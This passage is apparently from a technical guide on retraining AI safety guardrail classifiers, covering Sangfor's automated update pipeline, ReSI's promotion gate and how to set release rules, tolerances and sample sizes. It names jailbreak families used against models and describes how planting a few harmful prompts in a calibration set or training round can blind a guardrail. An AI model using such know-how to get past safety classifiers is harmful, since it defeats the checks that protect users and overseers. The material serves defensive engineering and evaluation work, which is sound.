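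For a new kind of harm, the harmless half of the training data consists entirely of hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. One threat was dangerous safety advice. A harmful example tells the reader to switch on the exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart describes the same leak in the same tone but says to open the windows and leave. If the harmless half had been cooking questions, the guardrail could have learned to flag any mention of gas.

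A judge model checks every label. Ming and colleagues found that a judge asked a general question about harm tended to flag both examples in a gambling pair or clear both. So the system turns the security team's description into two sets of instructions. With the first, the judge checks the "harmful" examples for texts that the policy exempts, such as a study of probability. With the second, it checks the "harmless" examples for betting advice presented as analysis. Examples that fail go back for rewriting.

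After a person confirms the threat, nobody reads the labels unless the round fails. The models that write the examples and the judge that checks them use the same description, so a mistake in it would affect all 4,000 examples and the judge would approve them. Ming and colleagues give no error rate for the finished labels.

### Training on what the incumbent gets wrong

Next, the system has the incumbent label each example eight times. An example is "hard" if the incumbent is wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or less. For each label, the system keeps all the hard examples and adds either a quarter or half as many easy ones. It uses half for the label that the incumbent already handles better.

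The published totals for gambling imply that 1,520 harmful examples and 560 harmless ones were hard for the incumbent. With the easy examples added, the training set had about 1,900 harmful and 840 harmless examples. It was still weighted heavily towards harmful examples, where the incumbent was weaker, but less so than the hard examples alone.

Keeping every example the incumbent appears to get wrong raises the share of wrong labels, because a wrong label makes a correct verdict look like an error. Suppose 2% of the 4,000 examples have the wrong label, and the incumbent judges 80% of all texts correctly. It will disagree with the label on 784 correctly labelled examples and 64 mislabelled ones, so 7.5% of these hard examples have wrong labels, compared with 2% of the whole batch. The share is higher when the incumbent is more accurate, and would reach 28% at 95% accuracy. A developer with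 money for only a few hours of human review should use them to check the labels of the hard examples.

Ming and colleagues tested the rebalancing on two threats, gambling and role-play (requests to speak as a character, which can contain a harmful request). They chose gambling because v0 let most of it through, and role-play because v0 blocked nearly all of it.

| Training examples | Gambling: recall / false positives / F1 | Role-play: recall / false positives / F1 |
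|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 42.6% / 17.8% / 52.4 | 97.4% / 66.9% / 84.1 |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% / 2.0% / 97.3 | 97.6% / 1.4% / 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% / 8.8% / 90.1 | 89.4% / 3.1% / 93.6 |
| Rates reversed | 96.6% / 8.0% / 94.0 | 95.3% / 1.4% / 97.3 |
| Rates as in SESG | 98.9% / 1.5% / 98.6 | 97.7% / 1.7% / 98.4 |

(For hard examples only on role-play, Ming and colleagues print an F1 of 89.37, which repeats the recall figure. Their recall and false-positive rate give 93.6.)

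Dropping the easy examples clearly hurts performance. The evidence that rebalancing is better than using all 4,000 examples is weaker. The two methods tie on role-play, and the 1.3-point gain on gambling is a difference of nine texts out of 756. Rebalancing does reliably save training data, since it reached these scores with 2,740 and 2,235 examples. This helps a system that trains on every past example in every round, but a developer with a small dataset could skip the step.

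### The routing rule

Each round trains a new model from the base model (Qwen3-1.7B, a general language model) on all the data kept so far. Ming and colleagues write in their overview that training starts from the incumbent, but their method description and training settings both name the base model.

The system then tests the candidate on the new threat and on all earlier ones, and the scores determine what happens next.

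| F1 after training | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 90 on the new threat | Write new examples, and hand the threat to people after a second failure |
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Run a corrective stage, then test again |

The corrective stage uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model labels each example eight times and gets a reward for correct labels. The penalty is larger for missing harm than for flagging a harmless text, and the examples the model keeps getting wrong get the most weight.

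The rule is simple, and Sangfor set it in numbers, which is more than many developers do. The next section covers how to write a better one, but two weaknesses affect how far one can trust the results here. The rule compares each score only with the previous version's, so the score for a threat could fall five points in every round without stopping a release. The same F1 score also allows very different false positive rates, depending on the test set. A version that caught every threat text could score 95 while flagging a fifth of the harmless texts in the role-play set, but only 9% of those in the gambling set.

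A round takes about 16 hours: two for the security team to confirm and describe the threat, five to write the examples, three to check and rebalance them, and six to train on eight H100 processors. The corrective stage adds about eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. These hours don't include the release review, which Ming and colleagues mention separately.

Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and the system produced a version that passed the routing rule for 14 of them. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data. Its update failed twice because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues publish detailed scores for six of the threats.

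### From v0 to v6

The table gives F1 on each threat, with bold marking the first version trained on it. The last row gives the score of a classifier that flags every text. That score isn't from Ming and colleagues, but was calculated from the sizes of their test sets.

| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
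|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| v1 | **96.7** | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| v2 | 96.1 | **99.0** | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| v3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | **99.2** | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| v4 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | **98.6** | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| v5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | **98.4** | 68.7 |
| v6 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | **97.0** |
| Flags everything | 69.8 | 69.4 | 82.1 | 64.2 | 79.7 | 62.4 |

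The score for every threat rises above 95 in the round that trains on it and stays there. Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds on three other base models with two to eight billion parameters, and the final scores were again above 95 on all six threats. The system can quickly teach a classifier a known threat while preserving what it learned in earlier rounds.

Each version protected Sangfor's customers against the threats it had been trained on but left them nearly as exposed to the next. Before the guardrail was trained on mathematical notation, in which a harmful request takes the form of equations to solve, its score on that threat rose from 58 to 69 over five rounds, only six points better than flagging everything. Its score on role-play rose by about three points in the four rounds before it was trained on that threat, and its score on gambling rose by under eight points in the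 three rounds before.

The corrective stage at v5 may even have made that worse. It raised the score on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved every earlier threat, but the score on mathematical notation, still unseen, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. F1 alone doesn't show whether the guardrail missed more attacks or flagged more harmless texts. One drop also doesn't establish a pattern, and the same stage at v1 had raised the score on dangerous safety advice, also unseen at the time, by two points. The drop would not have affected the routing decision, because the routing rule tests only threats that the guardrail has already trained on.

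The role-play column shows how much F1 can hide. With a score of 84, v0 looks like a decent classifier that needed some polish. In fact it caught 97% of the attacks and flagged 430 of the 643 harmless texts. The repair at v5 consisted almost entirely of blocking fewer people. (Two-thirds is not v0's error rate on ordinary role-play. The harmless texts in these test sets are mainly ones that the guardrail had wrongly flagged in production, along with difficult cases from the security team.)

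Ming and colleagues say the guardrail let through the harmful texts in the test sets. That can't be true of all the role-play attacks, because v0 caught nearly all of them. Where it is true, testing on texts the guardrail missed exaggerates the gain from retraining, as it did for Dinan and colleagues.

The test sets used to decide on deployment are probably the same ones used for the published scores, because the appendix lists only one set per threat and the scores after the corrective stage are identical to those in the trajectory. If so, the scores above 95 on each new threat are not independent evidence, since a version that scored lower would not have become v1 or v2. The distortion is probably small here, because all six scores are more than a point above the threshold and most are three or four points above it. It would be larger in a system that kept retrying until a version passed.

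Ming and colleagues also built three test sets from published attacks, which give a more independent check. These sets contain only harmful texts, so a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score, and the F1 values overstate the guardrail's performance. On LogicBreak, an attack that uses formal logic, an F1 of 92.4 corresponds to a recall of 86%, meaning the guardrail missed 71 of 500 attacks. Between v0 and v6, recall rose from 56% to 86% on LogicBreak, from about 60% to 89% on a classical Chinese attack, and from 70% to 94% on a role-play attack. These are real gains on attacks that Sangfor didn't write, though it had trained the guardrail on the same techniques.

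F1 changed little from v0 to v6 on six general safety benchmarks. It rose slightly on four, fell slightly on one and stayed the same on one. On the OpenAI benchmark, F1 fell four points at v4 and then mostly recovered. v4 still passed the rule because the rule doesn't cover general benchmarks. There is no false-positive rate on ordinary customer traffic for any version, and that is the figure a Sangfor customer would most want.

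The comparison with other guardrails also needs care, because some low scores could reflect a different policy as easily as a failure to detect the problem. Eight public guardrails scored between 0 and 27 on false territorial claims, such as a question that assumes Chongqing is a South Korean city. Sangfor's policy follows the content rules of the country where its customers operate, but other developers may never have meant to block such a question.

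### Starting from the base model or from the incumbent

Sangfor discards the incumbent's weights in each round and starts training again. Many developers would rather continue training the incumbent, since it can already do most of what the candidate needs to do. This risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of network security, defines as a collapse in performance on old tasks after training on new data. One remedy is replay, in which the developer stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks.

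The order of training also matters for protected models. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-stage training experiment in which a model lost more of its safety when it learned an ordinary task after safety training than when it learned the task before.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested what happens without replay. They trained a small classifier on about 19,000 everyday prompts, harmful and harmless. Then they updated it with around 50 attacks of a single type, one at a time, and tested it on 50 more of that type. The updates contained no harmless prompts and no old ones. They ran one version that could change all the classifier's weights and another that used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

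Over ten types of attack, both versions ended with a median detection rate of 100%. On the old prompts, F1 was 85 with LoRA and 80 with full training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserves more of what the classifier knew. But a classifier that flagged all the old prompts, 640 harmful and 314 harmless, would score 80.3. The fully trained version scored between 80.0 and 80.1 after each of the ten attacks, so it had very likely learned to call everything harmful, which would also explain its detection rate.

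The LoRA version's F1 of 85.2 could mean 80% recall with a 16% false-positive rate, or 95% recall with a 57% false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues report neither recall nor the false-positive rate after the updates. The LoRA version's F1 changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, so any weakness it had was mostly there from the start.

This was also a mild test of forgetting, because the classifier went back to its original state before each new type of attack. In a further experiment, one classifier learned all ten types in a row. But Yang and colleagues tested it on each type only just after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier still recognised the first type after learning the tenth.

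Labelling is another obstacle to running such a system unattended. AdaptiveGuard updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. In the experiment, every prompt used for an update was a real attack, but the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one live request in 10,000 were an attack, it would flag more than 300 harmless prompts for each attack. Training on all of them as harmful would wreck the classifier within days, so someone has to label them first.

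Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because these texts are not unusual in form, and the scores stayed at 19 and 70 respectively. For the other four threats, they gave it all the examples SESG had generated, and it finished between 3 and 12 points behind v6. The two systems differ in training method, amount of old data and starting point, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap. They did not try continuing to train their own incumbent on the same examples.

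| Start from | Train on | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | All data, old and new | Bad examples can be taken out completely | Cost grows, and verdicts can change anywhere |
| Incumbent | New data and some of the old | Fast and cheap | Old mistakes stay, and a small sample may leave out a rare threat |
| Incumbent | New data alone | Fastest | Forgetting, or flagging everything |
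| Incumbent, left unchanged | New data, in an additional model | Old models stay as they were | A text may go to the wrong model |

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes the last of these. The developer trains a separate expert model for each new threat and updates only the router, which assigns each text to an expert. This avoids forgetting in the experts, but the router changes in each round and needs the same tests as any other classifier.

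Retraining from the base is practical for a guardrail of Sangfor's size. Six rounds added between 12,000 and 17,000 examples to the original 200,000, so the training time has hardly grown. Starting from the base helps most when something goes wrong. If a developer discovers in round six that an attacker planted examples in round two, they can remove those examples and train a new model from the base. A model that has been trained continuously through all six rounds would still be influenced by the planted examples, and further training might not remove that influence.

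Continuing to train the incumbent makes sense for larger classifiers, or as an emergency patch until the next full retraining. The training data should then include old examples of both labels, especially harmless ones. To choose between the methods, a developer can train three candidates on the same new examples: one from the base model with all the old data, one from the incumbent with a replayed sample of old data, and one from the incumbent with no old data. If the second matches the first on old attacks and harmless traffic, continuing from the incumbent is good enough for now. The developer should repeat the comparison every few rounds, because forgetting can build up too slowly to show up in a single round.

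## Writing the promotion rule

A developer wants the candidate to be more robust than the incumbent and no worse on harmless use, but two people can read the same results and disagree about whether it meets that standard. To avoid this, a promotion rule lists in advance the conditions the candidate must meet. Each condition specifies a test set, a measure, a limit, and the version or number to compare with.

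Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give a general form for such rules. They ask when a manufacturer should be free to replace one version of a diagnostic program with another. With $m_k$ for the measures, where higher is better, and $\epsilon_k$ for the loss they tolerate on each, a new version is acceptable if

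$$m_k(\text{new}) \ge m_k(\text{old}) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(\text{new}) > m_k(\text{old}) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

Requiring improvement on "at least one" measure is too loose for a safety classifier, because a candidate could pass by wrongly blocking slightly fewer people while losing as much recall as the tolerance allows. The developer should decide before the round which measure has to improve and by how much. Usually that is recall on attack families kept out of training, but in a round meant to reduce wrongful blocking it would be the false-positive rate on hard negatives.

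A rule for a general-purpose assistant might look like this, with numbers that each developer would have to choose:

| Tested on | Condition | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Attack families never trained on | Recall at least 3 points higher | Incumbent |
| Old attacks | Recall at most 1 point lower | Best version so far |
| Ordinary traffic | False-positive rate at most 0.1% | Fixed budget |
| Hard negatives | False-positive rate at most 5% | Fixed budget |
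| Each category of harm | Recall at least 95% for biological weapons, 80% for fraud, and so on | Fixed floors |
| Each language and user group | Recall at least 75%, false-positive rate at most 0.3% | Fixed limits |
| Peak load | 90% of verdicts within 100 milliseconds | Fixed limit |
| Running cost | At most 5% of the cost of the protected model | Fixed limit |

The candidate has to meet every condition. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests such rules whenever a developer submits a new model. Users must write the measurement error next to each limit, for example "two points more accurate than the old model, give or take one". In its stricter mode, the system accepts a model only if the gain is still large enough after subtracting the error, so a measured gain of 2.5 points would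 not be enough in this example.

### Comparing versions at the same false-positive rate

For example, a developer's current classifier catches 80% of held-out attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a candidate catches 88% with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. When the developer raises the candidate's threshold to bring its false-positive rate down to 0.1%, it catches 79%. The eight-point gain came from a lower threshold, and retraining made the classifier slightly worse at the same false-positive rate.

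On ten million live requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the candidate at its original threshold would catch 80 more harmful requests and block about 30,000 more harmless ones. If the operator wants that trade, lowering the incumbent's threshold might achieve it without retraining. The developer should therefore also compare the two versions at a 0.4% false-positive rate, because a candidate that catches fewer harmful requests than the incumbent at one rate can catch more at another.

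To match the two versions' false positive rates, the developer runs both on a sample of harmless traffic and sets a threshold for each. With 100,000 texts and a target rate of 0.1%, the developer sets each threshold just below that version's 100th-highest score. The developer then keeps both thresholds fixed and measures recall and false positives on separate test sets. The current version also needs a new threshold, because its old one may no longer produce the rate it was chosen for.

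*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows how much the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change when the protected model is updated. The study tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the protected model's activations. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the protected model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

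A promotion rule based on AUROC, a common summary measure, would have missed this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while harmless texts cross the threshold. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. A classifier that reads only text is safe from this failure, but every retraining changes its scores too.

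In the nine comparisons of their first phase, Shire and Kim could restore the false-positive rate by setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts. This works only if the prompts are harmless. When they replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the probes caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts at the new threshold. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, only ten of the 1,000 prompts may score above the threshold, so the ten planted prompts were enough to raise it.

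Ordinary labelling mistakes can do similar damage. Suppose 500 of 100,000 texts labelled harmless (0.5%) are actually harmful. With a false-positive target of 0.1%, only 100 of the 100,000 texts may score above the threshold, so even a perfect classifier would catch at most a fifth of such harmful texts. Before setting a threshold, someone should read the few hundred highest-scoring texts in the sample and remove the harmful ones.

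Matching the rates on ordinary traffic does not match them on hard negatives, so the rule still needs a separate limit for those.

### The trouble with a combined score

Replacing the list with one number, such as F1 or a weighted average, lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. The formula determines how large a gain is needed to offset a given loss, and people may not have chosen that trade-off deliberately.

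Pal and colleagues' best configuration at Uber checks messages against a list of permitted intents. When they added a list of forbidden intents, recall rose from 95.3% to 98.0% and the false-positive rate rose from 3.6% to 8.2%, but F1 fell only from 95.8 to 95.0. A rule that allowed F1 to fall by one point would have accepted a version that wrongly blocks more than twice as many messages.

The tianpan.co blog post *The Refusal Calibration Your Two Separate Evals Keep Undoing* takes the opposite view. It describes a company where one team measures refusals of harmful requests and another measures answers to legitimate ones. Each team ships improvements that undo the other's, and neither notices because the damage appears on the other team's dashboard. The post proposes giving every test case a correct action, such as refusing, answering or asking for clarification, and scoring how often the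 model picks it. The post claims that nobody can game this score by making the model more or less cautious on all requests.

That claim holds only if each change in caution reduces one kind of error about as much as it increases the other. Lowering the threshold of the candidate above raised its recall by eight points and its false positive rate by 0.3 points. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, its share of correct actions would rise from 89.95% to 93.8%, although the classifier would be no better at telling the two apart. The post is right that one decision has to cover both kinds of error, and a rule with separate conditions does that if the same people apply all of them to the same candidate.

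A combined score still has a use once several candidates have met every condition and the developer has to choose among them.

### Categories, languages and lost detections

Overall recall is also a combined score, so it can rise even when recall in one category falls sharply. In a test set with 900 cases of harassment and 100 about biological weapons, if recall rises from 80% to 90% on harassment and falls from 95% to 50% on weapons, overall recall still rises from 81.5% to 86%. Setting a minimum recall for each category would keep such a version from being promoted. The minimums should be highest where a single miss could do the most damage.

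False positives need the same treatment. A classifier can wrongly block 3% of harmless requests in a language that makes up 2% of the traffic and still stay within an overall budget of 0.1%, if it blocks only 0.04% of harmless requests in other languages. Speakers of that language would be wrongly blocked 75 times as often as everyone else. If the developer doesn't know who the users are, it can group requests by type of customer instead, such as schools, hospitals and software companies.

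One way to protect a category is to forbid any drop in performance on it. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this when sorting business documents. The customer names the critical labels, and the system refuses a candidate if its F1 on any of them is lower than the current model's. The system also refuses a candidate if performance drops on a fixed set of examples kept out of training.

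They also tested the gate, which few developers do. They trained a candidate on data in which 60% of the documents that should have had the critical label were given a wrong one. The candidate's F1 on that label was 0.345, compared with 0.609 for the current model, and the gate blocked it. Any developer can run this check, but a loss this large would be hard to miss. Corrupting the data a little at a time until the gate lets a bad candidate through is more informative.

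Two features of their rule are not worth copying. If the customer names no critical labels, any candidate that finishes training goes into use. And forbidding any drop in score becomes very strict when there are many categories. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has about an even chance of scoring a little lower on each, so with ten categories it would pass roughly one time in a thousand. Setting a fixed minimum score or allowing a small drop avoids this.

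Recall within a category can rise even when the new version misses cases the old one caught. *STRAL* (Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide which computer-security alerts an analyst should see. On one stream of alerts, updating the classifier raised recall from 36.11% to 40.29%. But the updated version missed 40.1% of the important alerts that the original had caught, about 2,300 of 5,800, while catching 3,000 that the original had missed. False positives rose by 151%.

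For a safety classifier, the net change in detections understates the harm of lost detections, because old attacks are often public. If an update catches 3,000 new attacks but misses 2,300 known ones that the old version caught, anyone who kept a list of the old attacks can use them again. The rule can limit these losses, for example to 2% of the old attacks that the incumbent catches. Renggli and colleagues let users cap the share of all verdicts that change, for instance at 10%, but that share also includes corrections. Separate limits on lost detections and on newly blocked harmless texts are more precise.

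### Delay and cost

A classifier that checks every request delays every answer, so a better candidate may be too slow to use. Pal and colleagues aim for 90% of guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. In their load tests on a single processor, 90th-percentile latency stayed at about 60 milliseconds from 5 to 50 requests a second, but the 99th percentile crossed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. The same guardrail would pass or fail depending on the percentile and load in the rule, so both should match what users experience at busy times.

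The rule also has to count requests rejected before they reach the classifier. Uber's guardrail rejects overlong prompts before running the classifier, and these make up 2.1% of production traffic. A false-positive rate calculated only from the classifier's verdicts would omit them, so a candidate with a shorter length limit could look faster and no less accurate while rejecting more users' prompts.

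### Tolerances that add up

A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points on the false-positive rate looks harmless, but its effect depends on what the developer measures it against. If each candidate may be 0.1 points worse than the previous version, ten rounds permit a full point. If each may be 0.1 points worse than the original, the total stays at 0.1 however many rounds follow. From a starting rate of 0.1%, the highest permitted rates are:

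| After | Measured against the previous version | Measured against the original | Harmless requests blocked per ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.2% | 0.2% | 20,000 in both cases |
| 5 rounds | 0.6% | 0.2% | 60,000 or 20,000 |
| 10 rounds | 1.1% | 0.2% | 110,000 or 20,000 |

A rule that compares each version only with the previous one can allow an increase from 0.1% to 1.1% over ten steps, even though nobody would approve that increase in a single step. Sangfor's routing rule has this weakness because it compares each F1 score only with the previous version's.

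In what drug regulators call bio-creep, each newly approved drug is slightly worse than the last, until the latest is hardly better than no treatment. Feng and colleagues simulated this problem for classifiers. They tolerated a loss of five points on sensitivity (recall) and on specificity (the share of harmless cases correctly let through). Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every update meets the definition of acceptable, yet both measures are 1.25 points lower after two updates and 6.25 points lower after ten. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last one approved, both measures ended well below where they had started.

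Comparing a candidate only with the original can let a much worse version replace the incumbent. If the original caught 80% of attacks and the incumbent catches 95%, a candidate that catches 81% still passes. In a second simulation, where the proposed versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, this policy did about as badly as approving every version.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. On each measure, the candidate must come within the tolerance of the best result that any of them achieved. They also use stricter statistical tests, because the chance of a wrong approval grows with the number of tests. The policy controlled bio-creep, but performance improved less than it could have. In the second simulation, comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance.

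These results assume that the population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the statistical guarantees no longer hold once the population changes, and the traffic of an AI service changes constantly. A score stored last year is therefore a poor reference. The developer should keep the old versions runnable and run them on the current test sets, so that all versions are tested on the same texts. For harmless traffic, the developer can more simply set a fixed false-positive budget that every version must meet on current traffic.

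### ReSI's gate

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) contains one of the clearest written promotion rules. The rule governs updates to the protected model itself, which learns to refuse attacks, so a false positive here is a harmless request that the model refuses.

In each round, three automated methods attack the current model $M_t$, and the successful attacks become training material. The system tries out combinations of attacks and training methods on a small scale, then trains the two most promising in full. Each resulting model $M'$ has to pass what Zheng and colleagues call a Pareto gate:

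$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ASR}(M_t) - \text{ASR}(M') &> 0 \\
\text{BC}(M') &\ge \text{BC}(M_0) - \epsilon \\
\text{IF}(M') &\ge \text{IF}(M_0) - \epsilon
\end{aligned}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. BC is benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, and IF measures how well it follows instructions. A new version must be safer than the current model, $M_t$, but its BC and IF are compared with those of $M_0$, the model before any safety updates. Each may fall below the original by at most the tolerance $\epsilon$, which is three percentage points, so small losses can't add up to more than that over several rounds. A true Pareto improvement would allow no loss. If several models pass, the one with the largest drop in ASR becomes $M_{t+1}$. If none passes, the system keeps $M_t$ and stops.

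For example, the gate rejected a version of the model Qwen that followed 92% of the test prompts' instructions, three points below the minimum. The original had followed 98%. The system continued training the rejected version with a different method, and the resulting version passed, scoring 96% and also resisting more attacks.

Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. In training, the system did not use X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that adapts to the model's answers.

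| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming attack success | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral | 2 | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin | 1 | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |
| Mean | | 86.01% → 31.45% | 94.2% → 94.0% |

Attack success falls sharply for every model. Mean benign compliance hardly changes, but Ministral and Safin each lost 2.8 points, which is seven more refusals among 250 harmless requests and only just within the tolerance. MAGIC, a rival training method, lowered Ministral's benign compliance by 12.4 points, a drop too large to pass the gate. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the gate, because ReSI also chose its data and training methods differently.

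Any gain above zero meets the safety condition, so one fewer successful attack on the 128 requests normally used to measure it is enough. The models' outputs are also partly random, so an exact copy of $M_t$ would sometimes score better than $M_t$ and pass. Zheng and colleagues rely on single runs and acknowledge that these don't establish statistical significance. Choosing the largest gain makes the problem worse, because one round can include up to 16 full training trials, all scored on the same requests, and the winner's gain is likely to be partly due to luck.

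The gate's test sets also overlap with the final evaluation. The gate uses 50 prompts each from the benchmarks for benign compliance and instruction following, and some of these prompts are also in that evaluation. For models that already resist nearly all of the 128 requests, it measures safety on 50 examples of another attack, H-CoT, which also count towards the final result. Zheng and colleagues state that these results are not independent evidence. The overlap weakens the benign-compliance figures, including the 2.8-point losses, which could be larger on new prompts. The X-Teaming figures are stronger evidence because X-Teaming was not used to select the models.

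But they share a judge with the gate. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. A 4 means the answer contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the attacker asked. An update that lowered every 5 to a 4 would therefore appear to stop every attack, even though the answers would still contain prohibited content.

Two further gaps are easy to close. When the gate measures safety with H-CoT, it lets success on the other 128 requests rise by up to two points compared with $M_t$. Because $M_t$ can change each round, success could rise by six points over three rounds. The gate also has no condition to prevent declines in science or general knowledge. Ministral's score fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

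### A shorter rule from practice

*Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's SecWest talk, gives a rule for an actual safety classifier. AI agents attack the live version, and the developers verify what got through and what it wrongly blocked. A retrained version ships only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

For a classifier on live traffic, a fixed budget is better than ReSI's three-point tolerance, which would allow 300,000 more wrongful blocks per ten million requests. A fixed budget also gives the developer a single number to justify. StackOne's fixed set of harmless texts serves a similar purpose.

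"Recall holds" is a weaker condition than ReSI's, since a candidate no better than the incumbent would pass. That makes sense for an update meant to reduce wrongful blocking, but otherwise it can lead to a series of releases that achieve nothing. Sandoval and Topcu, whose rule is similar, found that recall on held-out cases improved in only 44 of 79 accepted repairs. Each recall measurement was uncertain by three to seven points, so some of the 44 were probably no better and some of the other 35 no worse. The rule also has to specify which earlier version's recall the candidate must match. If it is always the previous version's, and "holds" allows for measurement error, recall can gradually fall over successive releases.

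A developer could combine the two rules. A new version would then have to improve on unseen attacks by a minimum amount, as in ReSI but with the minimum set well above zero, and keep false positives within a fixed limit, as in the talk.

### When no candidate passes

If a new version fails the promotion rule, the incumbent stays in use and the developer finds out which condition failed. Zheng and colleagues specify a repair for each condition. If the safety gain is too small, the system adds attacks from another source. If the model refuses too many harmless requests, the system writes harmless counterparts to the attacks and trains on both. If the model follows instructions less well, the system adds ordinary tasks to the training data or trains more gently. Most revisions start again from $M_t$, so a failed attempt doesn't carry over into the next.

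The same approach works for a classifier. If a candidate no longer detects old attacks, the training data needs more of them. If it fails in only one category, the developer should check that category's labels before adding examples. Răduță and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the gate blocks a candidate, a team traces the loss to a cluster of mislabelled pages, and the next candidate passes.

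Sometimes there is not enough data yet for a new version to pass. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier gradually takes over routine cases from a large language model. If no version of the small classifier is good enough, the large model handles everything, and a version that fails one day can pass later, after more examples have come in. Waiting leaves a safety classifier vulnerable to newly discovered attacks. In the meantime, the developer can block the exact texts of those attacks, send similar requests to a slower and more capable model, or have people review them.

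Each repair after a failure also makes the test set a little less reliable, so a pass on the ninth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. ReSI allows three revisions per stage, and Sangfor hands a threat to people after a second failure. Whatever the limit, the developer should record each attempt and test the final candidate once on cases not used in the repairs.

ReSI's loop stops permanently when no candidate passes in a round, which is reasonable for an experiment. A live service should end only that round, because the attacks continue.

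### Who may change the rule

The people who train the candidate should not set its limits or own its test sets. Renggli and colleagues separate an integration team, which writes the conditions and supplies the test cases, from a development team, which submits models. Their system can send the verdict to an address that the developers can't read, so they can't tune their models to it. At Uber, an independent reviewer must approve every activation. This separation matters more as AI systems take over the training. In ReSI, GPT-4o suggests how to revise a failed attempt, but separate software runs the tests and applies the gate.

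Setting the limits means deciding who bears which risk, so someone responsible for preventing harm and someone responsible for the users should agree on them. Otherwise, each will push for changes at the other's expense.

A rule sometimes needs to change, for instance when the policy adds a category or a budget proves impossible to meet. Each change should have a written reason and take effect from the next round, before anyone has seen the next candidate's results. It helps to apply the new rule to the last few candidates first. If it would have accepted one that the old rule rejected, the people who approve the change should know which one, and whether its developers asked for the change. If an urgent threat can't wait for the next round, the developer can release a candidate as a recorded exception and leave the rule as it is.

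## How many test cases the decision needs

A promotion rule sets limits on a classifier's true error rates, but the developer can only estimate those rates from a sample. With too few test cases, a bad candidate can pass by luck and a good one can fail. Checking the limit on false positives takes tens of thousands of harmless cases, because false positives are rare. Checking the limit on missed attacks takes fewer cases, but they have to come from many different attack techniques.

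### What zero false positives can prove

Suppose a candidate blocks none of 500 harmless prompts. If its true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{500}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

So the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times a budget of 0.1%. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit is about $3/n$ after no errors in $n$ cases. ReSI's gate tests benign compliance on 50 prompts, so even after a perfect score the true refusal rate could be almost 6%, twice the gate's tolerance.

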